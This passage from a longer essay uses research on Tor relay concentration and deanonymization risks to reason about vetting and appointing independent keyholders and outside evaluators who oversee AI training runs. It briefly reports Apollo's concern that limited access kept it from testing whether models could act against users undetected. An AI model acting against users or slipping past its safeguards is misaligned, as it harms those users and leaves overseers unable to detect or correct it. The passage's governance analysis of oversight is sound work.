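| Someone running one first and one last relay, with about 4% of Tor's bandwidth | All types tested | More than 80% within six months |
| One network | Worst-placed web users | 46% within a day |
| One network | Worst-placed users of all types | More than 98% within three months |
| One network | Best-placed web users | 44% within three months |

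An observer could link only around 1% of connections in most of these tests. The danger comes from repetition, as it did with KAX17, because a user who keeps making connections will eventually make one that the observer can link. When the observer was a relay operator, users took a median of 50 to 60 days to choose a hostile first relay, but chose a hostile last relay within two and a half days.

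Shared ownership greatly increased the risk of linked connections. For a typical web user, the median time to the first linked connection fell from more than three months to one day when an observer controlled two networks instead of one. Johnson and colleagues also looked at internet exchanges, the buildings where networks hand traffic to one another, and found 19 organizations that together ran 90 exchanges. Within 30 days, a single exchange could link 3.7% of the best-placed web users, but an organization could link 12.4%, so assessing each exchange separately would have understated the risk about threefold.

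I read these results more as a warning about shared ownership than as a forecast for today's users. In 2013, Tor users kept three first relays and replaced each after 30 to 60 days, and faster replacement gives an observer more chances to see a user's traffic. The simulations also assume that an observer who sees both ends of a circuit always matches them correctly. Perry argues that internet providers match the ends less accurately than relays do, because several circuits often share one connection, which mixes their traffic.

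Concentration can also grow when a well-meaning operator adds relays. Wang and Cho (2026), in *Who Carries Tor?*, measured which networks carried traffic towards Tor's relays from 2015 to 2025, giving more weight to relays with more bandwidth. At the start of 2024 a single Dutch network, SURF, lay on 59% of the weighted paths to last relays, up from almost nothing. This was because a Dutch non-profit had expanded from fewer than 20 last relays to more than 300, all behind SURF. The non-profit was adding capacity that Tor needed, and its relays were honest as far as anyone knows. But anyone who captured SURF could have watched more than half of Tor's traffic on its way out.

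Since 2023, no network has carried more than 8% of the traffic entering Tor, according to estimates from a limited set of observation points. Wang and Cho suggest placing new relays where they would most reduce the largest network's share, but have not yet fully tested the idea.

### Countries and treaties

A government can reach every network and relay on its territory, but Tor's ordinary rules for choosing relays do not take countries into account. At the start of December 2026, relays in Germany had 31.5% of the total selection weight, those in the Netherlands 19.5% and those in the United States 14.8%. If Tor chose first and last relays each in these proportions, both would be in Germany in about 10% of circuits.

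Requiring relays in two different countries would fix that figure, but governments cooperate. Relays in the Fourteen Eyes, a group of mostly Western countries that share intelligence, had 83.6% of the weight. By the same rough calculation, about 70% of circuits begin and end inside the group. Legal treaties, such as the one between the United States and Britain, create similar links. Traffic can also pass through countries that host neither relay, for example over an undersea cable.

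The 70% figure shows how little a rule about countries would achieve if it treated allied countries as independent. It does not mean that the 14 governments read that much Tor traffic. To do so, they would have to record the traffic at both ends, share it and match it.

### How avoiding an observer can reveal the user

Researchers have designed many schemes in which a Tor user's software works out which networks lie between her and each relay, and avoids any network that would see both ends of her connection. But her choice of relays then reveals where she is, because the best relays for a user in Oslo differ from the best relays for a user in Lima.

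Lu, Sun and Sun, in *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025), summarize earlier attacks on methods of choosing relays. Against one scheme, an observer could identify a user's network within ten guesses after seeing five of her relay choices, and within five guesses after seeing 15. Against another, seeing three of her choices of first relay typically narrowed her network to the equivalent of two equally likely candidates. In a third case, the attacker made a user's software visit chosen destinations and found her first relay 94% of the time after 300 visits.

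An attacker can also use such a scheme to decide where to put his own relays. If he knows that the software steers users in a certain city towards relays on certain networks, he can rent servers on those networks and wait for the users' traffic.

A user could instead list the companies and governments she fears, in effect her own adversary structure, and have her software avoid them. But if she avoided every relay within Turkey's reach, she would stand out from users who did not, and might reveal whom she feared.

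Lu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using a preference that is the same for every user. They want to protect against a network that falsely announces a relay's address as its own to divert the relay's traffic. Address owners can publish signed records that let other networks reject such announcements, and the share of first relays with this protection rose from 47% in January 2021 to 71% in May 2024. In one simulation of a busy network, halving the weight of unprotected relays would have given 90% of users a protected one. The rule doesn't reveal a user's location because it doesn't depend on it, but it offers no protection against a network that already lies on the normal route.

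A stronger version pairs users on protected networks with relays on networks that reject false announcements, and vice versa. It fully protected 48% of user-relay pairs. However, a user's choice of relays could reveal something about her network, though much less than under the earlier schemes.

### Whether to relax Tor's own rules

According to Perry, Tor's simple rules about families and addresses have the same flaw on a smaller scale. Suppose a user's first relay belongs to prsv.ch. Her software will never choose one of that family's 84 last relays. If she logs in to a website every day, the site's owner can see which last relays she uses. A user whose first relay is outside the family would use one of the 84 in about one circuit in 84, and the chance of using none of them in 300 circuits is only 3%. Their absence therefore suggests that her first relay belongs to prsv.ch.

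The software could let her use those last relays and switch to a spare first relay when she does. That would stop the leak to the website, but her internet provider would see the switch and learn something about where her traffic was leaving Tor.

Perry considers this a bad tradeoff because the rules stop only honest operators from seeing both ends, while the leak helps dishonest operators identify the first relay and focus on it. He writes that every successful real-world attack of this kind on Tor has relied on finding the first relay or on other extra information. In September 2024, nusenu (2024) passed on a reporter's claim that German police had located the first relays of several hidden services between 2019 and 2021. Because of the dates, nusenu wondered whether KAX17 was connected, but nobody has shown that it was.

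Under the 2025 proposal, the software would choose the first and last relays without considering families or address ranges, but would still reject circuits that used the same relay at both ends. The middle relay would only have to be in a different family and address range from the last. This is meant to stop one family or address range from supplying a whole circuit, so that leaked records from an honest operator would not expose the full path.

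In exchange, about one circuit in 780 could begin and end with prsv.ch. That matters little if prsv.ch stays honest and uncaptured, but an attacker who broke into its systems could compare timing at both ends, which the present rule normally prevents. The choice depends on whether captured honest operators are a bigger danger than hostile operators who exploit the leak. Perry's reading of past attacks suggests that hostile operators are the bigger danger, although an attacker who quietly watched both ends might never have been caught.

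A licensing panel would face this problem only if it kept its signers secret, perhaps to protect them from bribery. Suppose it identified signers by code numbers and published a rule that two signers from the same country could not approve a licence together. An outsider could study which numbers never appeared on the same licence and gradually work out which signers shared a government. If the panel already published its members' names and countries, outsiders would learn nothing more about them from its diversity rule.

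The proposal was still open in June 2026. It would apply only to Arti, Tor's newer software, and leave the older program's assorted exceptions unchanged. Perry also expects Tor to eventually stop using the same relays for both first and last positions, which might make it safe to restore some of the restrictions.

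## Vetting keyholders without making them depend on the vetter

Tor lets almost anyone run a relay and looks for hostile relays afterwards. A licensing panel with nine seats would check people before giving them keys, because replacing a bad keyholder after a dangerous training run would be too late. Vetting means examining a candidate's competence, loyalties and vulnerabilities, and should screen out people who are hostile, careless or easy to bribe.

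If one organization vets all nine keyholders, it has more influence over the panel than any one keyholder does. It will tend to pass people who resemble those it already trusts. Its files record who has debts, secrets or relatives abroad. If it can also withdraw its approval later, every keyholder has a reason to please it.

Vetting files are themselves a target. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which ran background checks for much of the federal government, disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of 21.5 million people. The background-check forms ask applicants about money troubles, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts, which is most of what someone trying to capture a keyholder would want to know.

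### Accuracy and variety

Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, worked out when a group should favour its most accurate members and when it should favour variety. In their model, a group combines its members' forecasts. Each member belongs to a type, and members of the same type are equally accurate and make errors that are more alike than those of members of different types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but in a large group the type whose members' errors are least alike should dominate, even if each of its members is less accurate.

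The reason is that averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose a panel has a members of one type and b of another. Their errors have variances v₁ and v₂, two members of the same type have covariance c₁ or c₂, and two members of different types have covariance c₁₂. The variance of the panel's average error is:

(a·v₁ + a(a − 1)c₁ + b·v₂ + b(b − 1)c₂ + 2ab·c₁₂) / (a + b)²

In an invented example, specialists who passed a single vetter's test have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each other. Outsiders from varied backgrounds have a variance of 2 but a covariance of only 0.2 with each other. The covariance between a specialist and an outsider is 0.1.

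| Panel size | Mix with the smallest error | Variance for that mix | Variance with specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 specialist | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 specialists, 1 outsider | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 3 specialists, 6 outsiders | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 29 | 7 specialists, 22 outsiders | 0.23 | 0.52 |

With these numbers, nine outsiders (0.40) would do better than nine specialists, although each outsider's error has twice the variance. If the specialists' errors were less alike, the best mix would contain more of them.

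*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to forecasters who may be biased. It found that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly in large groups, so a panel should still limit how much incompetence it accepts for variety. Useful variety is also hard to see from outside. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018), psychologists found that demographically mixed groups usually predicted little better than groups of similar people. A mix of nationalities may therefore improve a panel's judgement only slightly, though it does reduce the number of keyholders that one government can reach.

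All of this work concerns honest mistakes in a combined estimate, so the risk of capture needs a separate calculation.

### How safe the vetter has to be

Suppose each of the nine keyholders on the example panel has an independent 10% chance of capture, and vetting halves it to 5%. The chance that five or more are captured then drops from 0.089% to 0.0033%, a reduction by a factor of about 27.

Suppose someone can capture the vetter with probability q, and that doing so gives them at least five keys. The vetted panel's total risk is then q + (1 − q) × 0.0033%. This equals the old 0.089% when q is about 0.086%, or 1 in 1,170. If q is higher, vetting makes the panel less safe.

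Very few organizations could show that their chance of being captured is below 1 in 1,170. But the figure depends heavily on the assumptions that the unvetted panel has no common cause of its own and that a captured vetter hands over five keys outright.

| Situation | Vetting stops being worthwhile when the vetter's chance of capture passes |
|---|---|
| No other common cause; a captured vetter delivers five keys | 0.086% (1 in 1,170) |
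| No other common cause; a captured vetter only leaks its files, which raises each keyholder's risk to 30% | 0.87% (1 in 115) |
| A 2% common cause that vetting does not touch; a captured vetter delivers five keys | 0.033% (1 in 3,000) |
| A 2% common cause that vetting halves; a captured vetter delivers five keys | 1.0% (1 in 96) |

The last two rows use the 2% common cause from the earlier calculation, with each keyholder's total risk before vetting still at 10%. Vetting that only removes weak individuals lowers that panel's risk from 2.03% to 2.00%, a gain so small that only a very safe vetter is worth using. If the vetter also discovers what the keyholders share and the panel acts on it, the gain is about 30 times larger, and a 1% risk of losing the vetter becomes tolerable.

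The danger also depends on whether the vetter can already pressure the keyholders. The US government can pressure A to E, so letting it vet them adds less danger than the table suggests. Letting it also vet F, G, H and I would extend its influence to the whole panel.

The assumption that vetting halves the risk is invented too. A real figure would depend on what the checks can find.

### What background checks catch and miss

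OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* describes an ordinary company background check. Subcontractors must verify each person's identity, employment and education, where the law allows, and search criminal records wherever the person lived or worked in the previous seven years. On a licensing panel, these checks would catch an impostor, an invented degree or a recent fraud conviction, but they would not reveal that D, E, G and H have the same funder.

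*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) warns against assuming that background checks will solve the insider problem. One of its cases is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. Opening the vault took two officials, so the robbers held the families of two officials hostage until the men helped them take more than £26 million. Because the robbers could coerce loyal officials, background checks would not have prevented the theft.

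That case suggests asking how a candidate could be coerced as well as whether she is honest. It also shows why keeping a written record of her vulnerabilities is dangerous.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie suggest background checks on staff at the factories that would make security processors for AI chips. The checks would look for connections to national intelligence agencies or other hostile groups. But an agency usually knows its own agents and has no reason to name them. If American officials did all the checking, they would be better at finding Chinese agents than American ones, and the reverse would be true of Chinese officials.

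Aarne and Petrie add other safeguards to these checks. Each major bloc could keep a representative on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the processors, which would be assigned to testing facilities at random. Inspectors would also examine perhaps one in a thousand finished devices very closely. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

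A panel cannot take its keyholders apart to inspect them or check only one in a thousand, so it has to rely more on its other precautions. Aarne and Petrie suggest authorizing teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process, and rewarding them if they succeed. A panel could similarly send its vetter an unsuitable candidate with a convincing false history and see whether she passes.

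### When the authority that grants a clearance withdraws it

A panel could save itself work by requiring members to hold a government security clearance, but the government could then disqualify members by revoking or suspending their clearances. For example, on 9 April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, whom he had dismissed as head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2020. Trump also ordered them to suspend clearances held by people at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

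The government's stated reasons for the order were that Krebs had abused his office, that CISA under him had suppressed conservative views in the name of fighting disinformation, and that he had falsely denied that the 2020 election was rigged. Courts and recounts had found no fraud that could have changed the result. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. A week after the order, Krebs left the company to contest it.

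The memorandum made accusations against Krebs but none against his colleagues individually, who came under review because of where they worked. If all of a panel's members needed American clearances, one such order could suspend five keyholders at once, enough to block every run. The order alone would not produce a signature, but if the same government also cleared the replacements, it could first block the panel and later control it.

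A vetter needs some power to act quickly. If C has sold her key, the panel cannot wait a year for a hearing. For similar reasons, American law gives the government wide discretion over security clearances, and in 1988 the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to one. That discretion may suit a government choosing its own staff, but it is a poor fit for keyholders, because their job may include refusing the government.

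### Evaluators inside AI companies

Nobody appoints keyholders for training runs yet. The closest working arrangements began in late 2026, when AI companies started letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators can publish a warning but cannot stop a run, so capturing them yields less than capturing a keyholder would. Their terms still show how much control a company keeps when it invites outside evaluators in.

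On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

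| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | METR takes no money from AI companies; the others have their own terms | Presumably each company |
| Who clears them for access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | No common standard yet |
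| Who redacts? | Anthropic, but it cannot veto a report | OpenAI, but it cannot veto a report | No common standard yet |
| Who can end the work? | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | OpenAI, by withdrawing access or not renewing a pilot | Presumably each company |

METR is most independent in its funding. It relies mainly on donations, accepts none from employees of the leading AI companies, and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from those companies. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who works in a company's office, on the company's equipment, can more easily be independent of it financially than operationally.

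Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two are socially too close. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

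Gyges wrote in September, before the terms were public. METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but it is little guide to what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major product, and the point about revocable access still stands.

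Redaction is a more immediate limit. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it means. Redaction need not be this heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

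### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI had also helped to decide what it would be tested on by setting out beforehand what it wanted assessors to examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists four areas and seven principles. One of the principles is time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible when a report describes a security hole.

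*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which are unusually specific about editing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. An employee who tells Apollo about a serious problem therefore relies partly on her employer to confirm it.

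Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits publicly as essential, and Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far to establish whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. A keyholder with the same right could at least tell the public that she was signing without having seen enough.

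The pilots are short. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that lasts six weeks. Anyone hoping for a second contract has a reason to be agreeable during the first, as the auditors in Gujarat had, although OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

A company can also buy its evaluator outright. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If a custody service or a keyholder's employer accepted such an offer, the panel would need to know the same day.

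METR appears in both arrangements. The European AI Office also pays it for technical help, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is one of its partners and funders. None of this suggests that METR has done anything wrong, and few organizations can do the work. But if F trusted the British institute, H trusted the European office and A trusted an evaluator's report on the developer, all three might be relying on METR.

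The accord's auditors could widen the choice or repeat the problem six times. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a partnership with the consulting firm in September, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field. That money could train many new evaluators, but it would also give a company under evaluation a large say in who they are. Under the accord, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

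### Splitting up the vetter's work

The most direct remedy is to use several vetters. Suppose three vetters each check three of the nine keyholders, vetting still halves each keyholder's risk to 5%, and capturing a vetter gives the attacker the keys of the three keyholders it checked. Capturing one vetter is no longer enough, because the attacker still needs two more keys. Vetting remains worthwhile until each vetter's chance of capture reaches about 0.72%, roughly eight times the limit for a single vetter.

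Matching vetters to the keyholders' existing dependencies helps. If A, D and G use custody service X, C, F and H use Y, and B, E and I use Z, a different vetter could check each service's customers. Capturing a vetter would then give the capturer the same three keys as capturing the corresponding service, so the vetters would add no new combinations of keys that a single capture could expose. This no longer holds if all three vetters buy their information from one database or hire the same investigators.

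The drawback of separate vetters is that nobody sees all nine files. One vetter might learn that the foundation funds D and G, and another that it funds H, without either learning that it funds all three. Putting every file in one place would solve this but recreate the original danger. If employers, funders and suppliers are public, only the personal details have to stay with the separate vetters. To compare those details, two vetters can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

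Vetters can also restrict access to information among their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. A vetter could similarly keep an investigator who knows about a candidate's debts from learning which panel the candidate is joining.

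### Standards, objections and lotteries

Published minimum standards make it harder for a vetter to reject people it dislikes, because a rejected candidate can show that she met the standards. But a capturer can also learn from them exactly which requirements his candidate must meet. Standards work better as a minimum, covering identity, basic competence and ties to the developers, than as a ranking that gives all nine seats to the highest scorers on one scale.

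Mutual objections address each government's tendency to overlook its own agents. Several bodies nominate candidates, and each can strike a few of the others' nominees, perhaps without giving reasons. If four governments could each strike two names from a list of 17, at least nine would always remain. Governments can use what they know about their rivals' candidates without revealing secret sources. However, people who have offended nobody survive most easily, and a panel of them may be slow to refuse anyone. Each government must also be limited to a few objections, or it could remove every candidate who might resist it.

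A lottery among qualified candidates takes the final choice away from the vetter. Suppose a captured vetter puts six of its own people in a pool of 30, and nine panel members are drawn at random. The chance that at least five of the six are drawn is about 0.5%. With ten of its people in the pool, the chance of at least five being drawn rises to about 10%, so the lottery protects the panel only while most of the pool is independent of the vetter.

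Lotteries also have some theoretical support as a way to get good decisions. The University of Michigan's *Random groups solve problems better than select groups* describes models by Hong and Page in which randomly chosen problem-solvers did better on average than teams of the best individuals, because the random groups had more ways of approaching a problem. That result comes from mathematical models and simulations, not from people under pressure, but it is a reason to worry less about a lottery's effect on competence. A plain lottery could seat five Americans by chance, so the panel would have to draw separately within each country or reject any draw that broke its limits.

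### Terms and dismissal

Once a keyholder is appointed, her independence depends mainly on who can take her seat away. A single long, nonrenewable term frees her from having to please whoever would decide on renewal, although she may still want to please a future employer. Staggering the terms slows down a captured appointing body. On a nine-member panel with nine-year terms and one replacement a year, the body needs five years to fill five seats. With three-year terms and three replacements a year, it needs only two.

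Long terms give keyholders more time to take on debts, marry or form new loyalties, so the panel would still need to repeat its checks. Each repeat check could in effect become a renewal, with keyholders needing the panel's approval to stay in their posts. One way to avoid this is to have the panel report problems but not decide what happens next.

Dismissal could then require agreement from several bodies, for example three of four appointing governments, and be allowed only on listed grounds such as bribery or a concealed tie to a developer. This applies Dalrymple's "quorum to change the quorum" to individual seats. Requiring too much agreement will protect some keyholders who should be removed, and three allied governments might agree more readily than three independent ones.

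The vetter could keep a limited power to suspend keys in emergencies. Suppose it may suspend no more than two keyholders at once, for 30 days, and cannot suspend the same person again on the same evidence. Seven of the nine could still sign, and five could still approve a run. A capturer using the vetter to block the panel would also need three of those seven to refuse. If the bodies then dismissed a suspended member, the panel would fill her seat from the lottery pool, so the vetter could not remove an opponent and choose her successor.
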